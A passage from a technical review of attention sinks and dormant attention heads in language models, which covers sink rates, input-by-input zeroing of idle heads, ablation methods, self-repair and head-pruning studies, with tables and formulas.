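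### A head in Gemma 7B with a known trigger

A single token triggers the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B's first layer. Barbero and colleagues compare the head's switching to an "if-else" statement.

In the example, the start token's value vector has the smallest norm and the apostrophe's has the largest, so no other attention pattern on that text could write a longer vector than full attention to the apostrophe. The head therefore goes from nearly its smallest possible output to nearly its largest.

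This evidence consists of attention weights and value norms. It clearly shows that the heads switch, but without a measured change in loss, it doesn't show how much the model depends on the switching. Barbero and colleagues also caution that the two modes hold only for inputs like those in training, because softmax attention spreads out as texts get very long.

### How GPT-2 builds the default

A head that switches needs a default to return to. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces this default in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In GPT-2, each head adds a learned constant vector $b$, the query bias, to every query. Before scaling, the attention logit is then

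$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i) \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

where $W_Q$ is the query matrix. The second term doesn't depend on $i$, so it raises or lowers the logit on token $j$ by the same amount for every token that attends to it. In layers 4 to 11, this term is usually far larger for the first token than for any other.

The cause is GPT-2's position encoding, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with three entries that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The query biases and key matrices together give most weight to those entries, so the first token's key aligns with the query bias in many heads.

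The researchers tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally between film reviews, maths word problems and code. They measured how much the tokens in the second half of each text attended to the first token, averaged over the heads of layers 4 to 11. In the unmodified model, the average was 0.563.

| Change to GPT-2 | Share of the original attention to the first token that remains |
|---|---|
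| Set the query biases to zero in every layer | 44.7% |
| Replace position 1's vector with position 2's | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 after the first feed-forward layer | 6.2% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 99.0% |
| Set the start token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
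| Zero the key matrices at the three huge entries | 65.2% |
| Zero the key matrices at three random entries | 100.0% |

Removing the start token's own content changes almost nothing, so the sink in this model depends on position, not on which token comes first. Transplanting the processed position signal to another token also moves the sink. No single change to the query biases or key matrices removes the sink completely, so the three components don't account for all of it.

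The bias term doesn't depend on the current token, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that ordinary tokens give the sink nearly identical logits. The term works like the fixed threshold in the worked example. However, the GPT-2 study averages over heads and doesn't examine what activates any one of them.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues found a sink in head 31 of the first layer, before any feed-forward layer has run. In that head, every token's query is nearly at right angles to every key except the start token's.

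### Sink rates on natural, random and repeated text

If heads switch with the input, we might expect the number of sink heads to change too. Gu and colleagues compared natural text with sequences of random tokens and with a single random token repeated.

| Model | Sink rate on natural text | On random tokens | On one repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
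| Llama 2 7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

Most sink heads stay sink heads on random tokens, so the pattern doesn't require meaningful text. The sink rate still falls in all four models, with the largest drop in Mistral 7B. This drop is slightly awkward for the no-op theory, since random text contains few real patterns for a head to act on. Random tokens may activate some heads by accident, but sink rates can't confirm that.

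The zeros have a mathematical explanation. Mistral and Llama models don't add position vectors to the tokens. They take position into account only by rotating queries and keys when computing attention. A repeated token therefore enters the first layer as the same vector $x$ at every position, and all its value vectors are the same vector $v$. The head's output at any position is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v = v$$

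whatever the attention weights are. Every token then leaves the layer with the same vector, and the argument repeats at the next one. The rotation still changes the weights, but Gu and colleagues prove that no token can keep a large share as the sequence grows, provided the queries and keys have bounded norms.

When the input is one token repeated, the sink rate is zero, but the heads are probably not active. Every copy has the same vector as the first token, so in layers where the first token has a tiny value vector, every copy does too. A head's output is then as small as if it had put all its attention on the sink. Repeated text is an extreme case, but it shows that a model's sink rate can be zero while its heads write very little.

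GPT-2 XL keeps its sink on repeated text because its position vectors make the copies different. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 62.28% to 1.44%, and 57.63% of heads had a sink on the fifth token.

### Why the subject of the text barely changes the rate

Gu and colleagues also measured sink rates on 17 kinds of text, including GitHub code, Wikipedia, legal opinions and emails. Each of the four models had similar rates across all 17 kinds at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, and the rates fluctuated slightly at 0.4. However, head 25 in Llama 2 7B clearly behaves differently on code than on Wikipedia.

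The two findings are compatible because the rate depends on how many heads are sinks, not on which ones. If head 25 stops being a sink on code while head 28 becomes one, the rate stays the same. Even if a single head switched, the rate would change by only 0.1 percentage points in a model with 1,024 heads.

On natural text, about 947 of Llama 2 7B's heads are sink heads and 77 are not. If the proportion of sink heads is the same on another kind of text, at most 77 heads can have left the group and 77 others joined it, which is about 15% of the model's heads. In Llama 3 8B, where only about ten heads fall below the threshold, the limit is 2%. If context-dependent heads are common in such models, most of them must stay above the threshold on every kind of text.

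A head can count as a sink head on two texts even if it is active much more often on one of them, because the threshold is low. Suppose a head gives the sink 95% of its attention on tokens where it is dormant and none where it is active. Its score exceeds 0.3 if it is dormant on at least about a third of the tokens. It could be active on nearly two thirds of the tokens in a piece of code and on none in a Wikipedia article, and still exceed the threshold on both.

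### Sinks beyond the first token

In Llama 2 7B, dormant heads tend to attend to the start token and to the first delimiter, such as a full stop. OLMo-7B has no start token, but the first token, whatever it is, becomes a sink, as does the first full stop. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the words of their test sentence into nonsense, many heads in layer 24 still divided their attention between the first token and the first delimiter. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, has only one sink on prose.

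They conjecture that the difference comes from the amount of code in the training data. Delimiters carry information in code, so a model trained on a lot of code would have less reason to treat them as empty. They estimate at most 0.16 trillion tokens of code for Llama 2, 0.41 trillion for OLMo and 2.6 trillion for Llama 3.1. However, OLMo's training corpus contains three trillion tokens, so about 14% of it is code. That is close to the 17% they give for Llama 3.1, yet the two models differ.

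In *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how common later sinks are. They ran the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 samples from each of 18 datasets and counted every token whose attention score was more than five times the average. Just under half of these sinks (48.2%) were the start token, while 28.5% were full stops, 18.9% line breaks and 1.9% colons. The later sinks appeared mainly in the middle layers. Many of the sinks they counted may be faint, because five times the average is only 1% of the attention in a 500-token text, far below a 0.3 threshold.

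Yu and colleagues also reduced the attention on later sinks, one head at a time, and spread it over the other tokens. Accuracy on MMLU rose in more than 76.8% of cases, and the largest loss they mention was 0.39%. If all these heads were dormant for good reason, moving their attention to ordinary tokens should mostly add noise and lower accuracy. Some heads may therefore attend to later sinks when they could do something useful, although changes of this size are weak evidence about any single head.

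The position of the second sink also varies between models. The first version of *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and OLMo-2 7B had their second sinks at different tokens when given the same question. Qwen2.5 7B mainly used the second token of the text as its sink, while the larger Qwen2.5 14B used the first.

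A first-token score misses heads that attend mainly to full stops when idle. It can also rate the same head differently on two texts if the first full stop comes early in one and late in the other. In Qwen2.5 7B, the score measures attention to the wrong token.

The score can also count heads that contribute to the model's output. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues replaced the first token's value vector with zeros in five consecutive layers at a time. In the Llama models, accuracy fell sharply when they did this in early layers, so attention to the first token was contributing something there. In later layers, the change did little harm to most models, but OLMo-2 7B was the exception.

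### Output norms vary with the kind of text

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead counted a head as dormant on a text when its average output norm was below 0.478 times the average for its layer. This standard is loose, because a head with 45% of the layer's average output norm counts as dormant. It is also relative, so a layer in which all heads have equally small output norms has no dormant heads.

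By this measure, the number of dormant heads depends on the text. Researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 educational web pages, each cut to 500 tokens, and read more than 100 of the most extreme cases. Prose and conversation produced the most dormant heads, while text with code, maths, citations, links or lists produced the fewest.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then tried to predict the share of dormant heads from simple features of the text. The share of characters that are letters explained 29.5% of the variance, and the probability that the text is English, as estimated by a language classifier, explained 18.3%. A combination of the two explained 35.8%. Text with more letters and a higher English score had more dormant heads. This contradicts the researchers' suggestion that fluent English may make more heads active because models have trained on so much of it. A simpler explanation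 is that structured text activates specialised heads, as with head 25 in Llama 2 7B.

Whatever the reason, the result supports step 3 of the hypothesis, at least for this model. More heads will be idle on a benchmark of ordinary prose than on one of code or formatted documents, and heads that seem removable when tested on prose may be active on the other two.

### Heads that change during training

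The same study followed dormancy through the training of OLMo-2 7B, using 109 checkpoints and the MMLU exam. Before the model had been trained on 5 billion tokens, fewer than 0.1% of heads were dormant. The share jumped above its final value at about 55 billion tokens, then slowly declined. At the end of this training stage, after 4 trillion tokens, an average of 16.5% of heads were dormant.

Individual heads did not all follow this curve. Some stayed dormant, some stayed active, and others went from active to dormant. Head 13 of layer 15 became dormant early in training and was active again by about 2 trillion tokens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that a dormant head would be unlikely to become active again under mutual reinforcement, in which a sink's high attention and small value strengthen each other.

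This counts against the idea that dormancy is permanent, but mutual reinforcement could still be correct, because it concerns tokens on which the head has nothing useful to add. A head that is active on a few triggers still receives a training signal from them. If the model finds a use for the head on more tokens, its average output can rise while its output on the other tokens stays the same. The change could also have a more mundane explanation. Because the measure is relative, head 13 could cross the threshold without changing if the other heads in layer 15 began to write less.

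### How many heads have a trigger

These cases show that a sink head can have a function, but not how many do. Guo and colleagues picked head 25 because it was easy to interpret, and a head with no function would not make an interesting example. The best available count comes from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who recorded how often each head was dormant over the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the other two.

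| Model | Heads | Dormant on at most 3% of questions | Dormant on at least 95% | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 63.9% | 1.6% | about 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 73.2% | 4.5% | about 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 76.9% | 3.4% | about 20% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 64.0% | 2.8% | about 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 81.9% | 0.8% | about 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 73.6% | 1.9% | about 25% |

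Between a sixth and a third of the heads are dormant on some questions and not on others. This probably overestimates how many heads switch between two distinct states, because a head whose output is always about half the layer average can cross the dormancy threshold from one question to the next.

The heads dormant on at least 95% of questions are the ones most likely to look redundant. Some may have triggers that rarely occur in exam questions, just as head 25's triggers would be rare in a test made only of encyclopedia articles, and others may have no function at all. A larger sample of the same kind of text can't distinguish these two cases. One head in Llama 2 7B and 12 in Qwen2.5 14B are dormant on all 14,042 questions, which means, with 95% confidence, that each is active on fewer than about one in 4,700 similar questions. This bound doesn't apply to code or text in other languages.

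## Silencing idle heads input by input

A dormant head produces little output on a given text, so the model should be able to do without it on that text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this across a range of models with a method called dynamic zeroing. They scored every head on every input, set the outputs of the heads that looked idle to zero, and checked whether the model's accuracy held up. They chose the heads separately for each input, so a head silenced on one exam question could be in use on the next.

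### How the test works

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 scores, made up of six basic scores and a second version of each that divides a head's score by the average for its layer. Two kinds of score matter most for the results. The *first-token score* is the sink score defined earlier, a head's average attention to the first token. The *output score* is the average norm of what the head writes. For head $h$ in a layer of $H$ heads, on a text of $T$ tokens, the output score and its layer-normalised version are

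$$n_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert o_i^{(h)} \rVert, \qquad r_h = \frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H} n_g}$$

A head counts as idle if $r_h$ is below a threshold (0.478 in the dormancy counts given earlier) or, when the first-token score is used instead, if that score is above a threshold.

The layer-normalised output score did best overall. In the first version of their study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried three scores that performed poorly or worked for only some models. One was attention to the second token, intended for Qwen2.5 7B. Another required high attention to the first token and a low value norm at that token. The third averaged the value norms of all tokens, weighted by the attention each token receives, and gave mixed results because typical norms differ between models. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* recommends combining high attention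 with a low value norm to find sinks beyond the first token. That is sensible for finding sink tokens, but the results above suggest that a raw norm threshold won't transfer from one model to another.

The 12 scores have different ranges, so the researchers set thresholds by quantile. For example, if they put the threshold at the 85th percentile of the first-token scores, about 15% of heads exceed it on average. The number still varies from one input to the next. They tried seven thresholds for each score, and the test then ran as follows:

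1. At each layer, the model computes the output of every head as usual.
2. The researchers score each head on the current input and compare the score with the threshold.
3. They replace the output of every idle head with zeros, at every token of the text.
4. The next layer works from the altered residual stream, and the process repeats.

They ran this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The main benchmark was MMLU, which has four-choice questions on 57 subjects. As checks, they used PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Both have two-choice questions.

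They also silenced random heads for comparison. This baseline is needed because a model can lose a few arbitrary heads without much damage. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), silencing five random heads of Llama 3.1 8B lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.21% on average, less than the variation between runs. Those five heads are about 0.5% of the model's 1,024, so the question is how many more can be silenced without much damage when a good score selects them.

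### How many heads the models can spare

The averages given earlier, 12.18% of heads for the best of the other scores and 4.61% for the first-token score, come from this test, which allows a 1% loss of accuracy on MMLU. In a model with 1,024 heads, those percentages are about 125 and 47 heads.

The gap varies a lot between models. In OLMo-2 7B Instruct, the figures were 19.54% and 1.46%, or about 200 heads and 15 heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first-token score did as well as any other. Meta made that model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and both mainly use the first token as their sink, so attention to the first token is a fairly good guide to which of their heads are idle.

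The figures also depend heavily on how much accuracy loss a researcher will accept. The first version of the study covered six models and reported results for three limits on that loss, averaged over MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). The table shows the largest share of heads the researchers could silence within each limit.

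| Model | Output score, no loss | Output score, within 0.5% | Output score, within 1% | First-token score, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.3% | 22.6% | 25.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 17.0% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 17.4% | 18.3% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 4.2% | 14.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.7% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.2% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 11.8% |
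| Average | 8.1% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 11.3% |

Allowing a loss of half a percent doubles the average share, and in Llama 3.1 8B it raises the share from 0% to 17%. The averages are higher than 12.18% because the models, benchmarks and thresholds are different, though the method is much the same. For OLMo-2 7B, the best share was 17.5% over these four benchmarks but 8.34% on MMLU in the later version.

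A stable accuracy score can also hide changes in individual answers. A drop of one percentage point on MMLU is a net loss of about 140 questions, which could happen if silencing heads turned 500 right answers wrong and 360 wrong answers right. The result shows that average accuracy stays nearly the same, but it doesn't show that the model still computes the same thing.

### Why a sink pattern and a small output come apart

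A head's output at token $i$ has two parts, one from the sink token $s$ and one from everything else:

$$o_i = A_{is}\, v_s + \sum_{j \neq s} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The output is small if both parts are small or if they cancel. The first-token score measures only $A_{is}$, and only when the sink is the first token, so it can be wrong in three ways.

A head may have several sinks, as many heads in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-2 7B do. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the first token and half to a full stop, and both tokens have value norm 0.05. Its output norm is at most 0.05, but its first-token score is only about 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, flagging about 14% of heads required a first-token threshold of 0.92, and this head would score far below that.

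A head can be idle because its values are small everywhere. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens that all have value norm 0.05, its first-token score is only about 0.05. Its output norm is at most 0.05, so it is as idle as a head with a perfect sink pattern.

The sink's value vector may not be small. A head that gives 95% of its attention to a token with value norm 1 writes a substantial vector at every position. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a possible use for this, called "catch, tag, release". In its mathematical construction, every token after a separator token attends to it and receives the same marker in its residual-stream vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports two groups of sinks in DINOv2, an image transformer. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value norms below 20% of the usual norm. Many sinks in deeper layers had ordinary value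 norms, and heads attending to them added nearly the same vector to every part of the image.

The first-token score misses idle heads that attend to other sinks or to tokens with small value vectors, and it flags active heads when the first token has a long value vector. Both errors show up in comparisons with the output score. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds so that each score flagged about 14% of heads. About 68% of the heads with high first-token scores also had low output scores, compared with 15% of randomly chosen heads. The number of heads flagged by both scores, divided by the number flagged by either, was 0.43 on MMLU and between 0.46 and 0.49 on the other three benchmarks. In the published version, the highest overlap they report between sets from different scores is 0.58.

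The two scores do almost equally well on Llama 3.1 8B in the table, at 19.1% and 19.6%. Two scores can therefore find about the same number of heads that the model can do without, yet select different ones. Some heads in only one of the sets are probably idle too, in which case 12% is an underestimate. Alternatively, the accuracy test may be too coarse to detect the loss of a few useful heads.

### Other texts and fine-tuned models

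First-token scores also shift when the text changes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that their distribution on MMLU differs considerably from their distribution on educational web pages. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$, so its average score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

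A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens gives the first token an average weight of 0.078 in a 60-token text and 0.014 in a 500-token text. Under the 0.077 threshold mentioned earlier for OLMo-2 7B Instruct, such a head counts as a sink head on any text of up to about 60 tokens, even though it has no sink pattern. A threshold tuned on one dataset is therefore a poor guide for another with longer or shorter texts.

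The researchers argue that the output score is more stable, but one of their comparisons only partly supports this. On ARC-Challenge, a first-token threshold of 0.95 flagged 4.2% of heads in OLMo-2 7B and 11.2% in Llama 3.2 3B, while an output threshold of 0.3 flagged 1.3% and 3.2%. The output score gives a smaller gap in percentage points, but with either score, Llama's share is about two and a half times OLMo-2's. The better evidence for the output score is that the same range of thresholds gave useful results in every model they tried.

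Fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into a chatbot or instruction-follower, had little or no effect on the scores. The researchers compared models using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one model's scores would have to move to match the distribution of another's. Models of different sizes within a family could differ more than a base model and its fine-tuned version. This fits the view that heads become dormant during pretraining. However, the distance doesn't show whether the same heads are idle in both models, because two heads could swap roles without changing the distribution.

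The removal results for OLMo-2 7B seem at odds with this, since the best share was 8.34% for the base model and 19.54% for the instruction-tuned one. If fine-tuning hardly changes how much the heads write, the difference must come mostly from how the model's accuracy responds to losing them. Fine-tuning could strengthen the model's preference for the right answer, so that small disturbances no longer change its answer. Whatever the cause, the share of heads a model can spare depends on more than how many of them write little.

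### What the accuracy test can't detect

A multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU uses only one prediction per question, made at the end of the text, where the evaluator compares the probabilities of the possible answers. What a head does at earlier tokens counts only if later layers carry it to that last position. Silencing a head that helps predict the next word in the middle of a question would raise the ordinary prediction loss but might not lower the MMLU score. The output score averages over all tokens, so the two parts of the test concern different positions.

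In the first version of the study, the researchers also tested three models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for which the model has to write out a solution. The model had five worked examples to follow. With the output score, they could silence 26.8% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 19.9% in Qwen2.5 7B and 16.0% in OLMo-2 7B and keep accuracy within 1%. With the first-token score, the shares were 16.8%, zero and zero. (The zeros partly reflect the thresholds, since they had not tried values below 0.5.)

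These results weaken, but don't remove, the objection that the heads look idle only because the test covers a single position. A written solution to a word problem is still a narrow kind of text, and an evaluator checks only the final answer. The published version leaves text generation to future work, and in it Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that zeroing a single wrongly chosen head can ruin everything the model writes afterwards.

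Another limitation of the output score is that it measures $o_i$ before the final matrix maps it to the residual stream, and that matrix can stretch some outputs and shrink others. If it multiplies one head's output of norm 0.4 by 3 and another's output of norm 1 by 0.2, the first head adds a vector six times as long as the second, although its score is lower. The silenced heads do add nothing, since the matrix maps a zero vector to zero, but the researchers may not have silenced the heads that were adding least.

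The score also classes each head as idle or active for a whole text, so it can miss the rare activity discussed earlier. It can miss idleness too, because a head that is dormant on 80% of the tokens may write enough on the rest to be classed as active. Silencing heads one token at a time would probably reveal more idleness.

### Zero or the average output

The choice of zero as the replacement also affects the result. One can split a head's output into its average over many texts, $\mu$, and the part that varies with the input, $\delta_i$:

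$$o_i = \mu + \delta_i$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta_i$. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average, $\mu$, so it removes only $\delta_i$. The average is sometimes taken separately for each position. The difference matters because later layers can come to depend on the constant vectors described earlier. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites an extreme example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head always adds 100 to the residual stream.

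Sink tokens are a likely source of such constants. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process several kinds of media, treats $A_{is} v_s$ as a shared bias that a sink adds to almost every token, and argues that a sink isn't redundant just because its value vector is short. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar view by studying the few extremely large entries in the vectors of sink tokens. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the 2024 paper found that setting these entries to zero severely damaged the models, but setting them to their average values did little harm.

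*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* provides the most direct comparison, using image models. The experiment replaced the sink's value vector in both groups of sinks and measured the change in the model's final vectors. Where the sink's value was tiny, it made little difference whether the replacement was zeros, the head's average sink value or a value from another image. Where the sink's value was substantial, zeros caused a large change and the average caused a much smaller one. Heads in the second group write something the model needs, but it is nearly the same for every image.

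*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compared the two methods on the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. These heads were selected because the model needs them, so most of their value is in $\delta_i$, and the similarity between the two results doesn't carry over to dormant heads.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues replaced idle heads' outputs with random noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the original values. In Llama 3.2 3B, they could do this to more than 11% of heads and keep MMLU accuracy within 0.5%, although zeros worked better. They attribute this to the output values averaging about zero. But a head can write the same vector on every token and still have entries that average zero, such as $(0.3, -0.3)$. A histogram of the entries wouldn't show the constant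 vector, and noise would remove it just as zeros do.

If some low-output heads write a useful constant, zeroing them makes the model look more dependent on its heads than it is. Mean ablation would then let the researchers silence more than 12% of heads, but it would count heads whose output carries no information about the text, a broader category than heads that write nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation anyway, because the practical forms of mean ablation its researchers tried often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. They use it to test whether the model needs a head at all, not to measure what the head does.

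The method could also do damage at the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zero an idle head's output at every position, including the first. If that head helps build the first token's vector, zeroing it could affect later heads that rely on the token as a sink. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves heads' outputs at the first token unchanged, because heads may read from it when nothing else in the text stands out, and it is the same for every input.

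### Telling an idle head from one with backups

Dynamic zeroing has a major advantage over the usual ablation test, which can't distinguish an idle head from one whose removal later parts of the model compensate for. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that this compensation may explain why earlier researchers could remove individual heads with so little loss in performance.

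They separate the two cases by measuring a head's *direct effect*, which is how much its output raises the model's score for the correct next token without passing through any later layer. They then replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, a method called resample ablation, and compare the changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

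Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The direct effect changes by about −0.5, so self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If the head is idle, its direct effect is already close to zero, so there is almost nothing to repair.

The direct effect is the dot product of the head's vector with a direction that depends on the correct token, so it can't exceed the product of their lengths. A head that adds a very short vector therefore has a small direct effect whatever the token is. This is why measuring the output *before* ablation is informative:

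| Output before ablation | Loss after ablation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Small | The head is idle on this text |
| Large | Small | Other parts compensate, or the test doesn't depend on what the head writes |
| Near zero | Large | The head is active on a few important tokens, or later layers are sensitive to a small vector |
| Large | Large | The head is active and hard to replace |

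When researchers silence heads with low output scores and accuracy holds, the natural explanation is the one in the first row. When they choose heads to delete at random or by their effect on accuracy, the result can't distinguish between the explanations in the first two rows.

Compensation is common enough that the distinction matters. Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B separately and measured the effect on a million tokens of its training data. They found self-repair in many heads, mostly in later layers, and similar results in other models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another layer compensated.

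Some of this self-repair comes from heads that work differently from the backup heads described earlier. *Copy Suppression* (2023) returns to the task in which GPT-2 small has to pick out the indirect object, and ablates the three main heads that copy the name. Two other heads normally lower the score of the copied name. After the ablation, these two lower it less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair.

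Some self-repair is purely mechanical. Before making its prediction, a transformer divides the residual-stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor shrinks and all the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. On the 2% of tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its greatest direct effect, the division enlarged the other contributions in 100% of cases with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed. The rescaling matters less for a multiple-choice test, because dividing the scores of all four answers by the same number doesn't change which is highest.

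The dynamic zeroing experiment also offers some evidence that idle heads don't compensate for the silenced ones. If dormant heads in later layers were backups, some should become active, and the share of dormant heads in those layers should fall. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that it didn't change. Heads that were already active could still have changed their output, which this measurement wouldn't show.

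The separation between idle and redundant heads is imperfect, mainly because the output threshold is loose. Some of the silenced heads could have a real direct effect that other parts of the model then restore. A stricter threshold would give cleaner evidence that the silenced heads are idle, but a smaller share of heads would meet it.

### Why the 12% is not a share of heads to delete

The 12.18% figure is an estimate of the share of a model's heads that are idle during one forward pass (a single run on one input), given a particular tolerance for lost accuracy and kind of test. It would be the share that could be deleted only if the same heads were idle on every input. In Llama 3.1 8B, an output threshold of 0.478 classifies about 14% of heads as dormant on the average MMLU question, but only 4.5% of heads are dormant on at least 95% of questions. These heads account for at most 4.5 of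 the 14 percentage points, so at least two thirds of the idleness comes from heads that are active on more than 5% of questions. Deleting those heads would also remove them on the questions where they are active.

The experiment also doesn't save computation, because the model must compute a head's output before the output can be scored and discarded. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that a small additional component might learn to predict which heads an input needs, but it is unclear whether that component would use less computation than it saves.

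*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* makes a similar distinction for heads that attend only to the start token. It argues that these heads are dormant rather than redundant, since removing them does little harm only because they contribute little. Reinitialising and briefly retraining them gave the model working attention heads, which deleting them would have ruled out.

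## Permanently pruning the heads that attend most to the first token

Pruning deletes the same heads for every input, unlike dynamic zeroing, so the model loses them even on texts where they are active. The belief that transformers have many spare heads comes mostly from pruning experiments, the first of which predate the idea of a dormant head.

### What the early studies removed

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleted heads from two trained transformers without retraining them. One was an English-to-French translation model, and the other was BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first zeroed one head at a time. In the translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 deletions made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation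 matches human ones. Four of those eight improved the score.

To delete many heads at once, they ranked them by an importance score:

$$I_h = \text{average over texts of } \left|\, o^{(h)} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o^{(h)}} \right|$$

Here $o^{(h)}$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Deleting the lowest-scoring heads first caused no noticeable harm up to 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

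The score multiplies what a head writes by how strongly the loss responds to it. A head gets a low score if it writes almost nothing, but also if it writes a lot that the task doesn't use. Ranking heads by this score therefore identifies removable ones without showing which of these reasons applies.

Michel and colleagues also repeated the pruning throughout the training of a smaller translation model. In the first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads deleted, so all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onward, they could delete up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score. Removable heads therefore appear during training, as dormant heads do in OLMo-2 7B, but the same pattern would appear if heads were specialising.

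In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues deleted a much larger share of heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, added a penalty for every open gate, and continued training until most gates closed. In an English–Russian translation model, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. In a model for film subtitles, they removed 44 of 48 and lost 0.25 BLEU.

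This result supports duplication more than dormancy. The surviving heads kept training while the others were pruned, and some gained additional functions. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations. Several heads also tracked the same grammatical relation before any pruning. The 79% therefore partly measures how well the surviving heads can learn to replace the deleted ones.

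The largest model in this early work is OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, tested it on 14 tasks, mostly question answering, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. They ranked the heads with the same kind of score that Michel and colleagues used, then deleted them 10% at a time without retraining. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

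However, they ranked the heads separately for each task, so the 70% they deleted differed between tasks. When they pruned the model using the ranking from ReCoRD, a long reading-comprehension task, accuracy on two commonsense tasks held up until half the heads were gone, but had fallen sharply once 70% were gone. A single ranking averaged over all 14 tasks gave accuracy on new maths questions within 1–2 percentage points of a ranking made for them. It did less well on LAMBADA, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

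Bansal and colleagues also scored how well each head could copy text on repeated sequences of random tokens. The model's total copying capacity fell steadily from the first deletions, so even the heads that mattered least on the 14 tasks had some ability to copy. The hypothesis would predict this, since those heads have a function that the tasks don't reveal. But the importance score doesn't separate a head's output from how sensitive the loss is to that output, so the study doesn't show that the heads were idle. Bansal and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that large models may be undertrained.

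### How averaging hides a rarely active head

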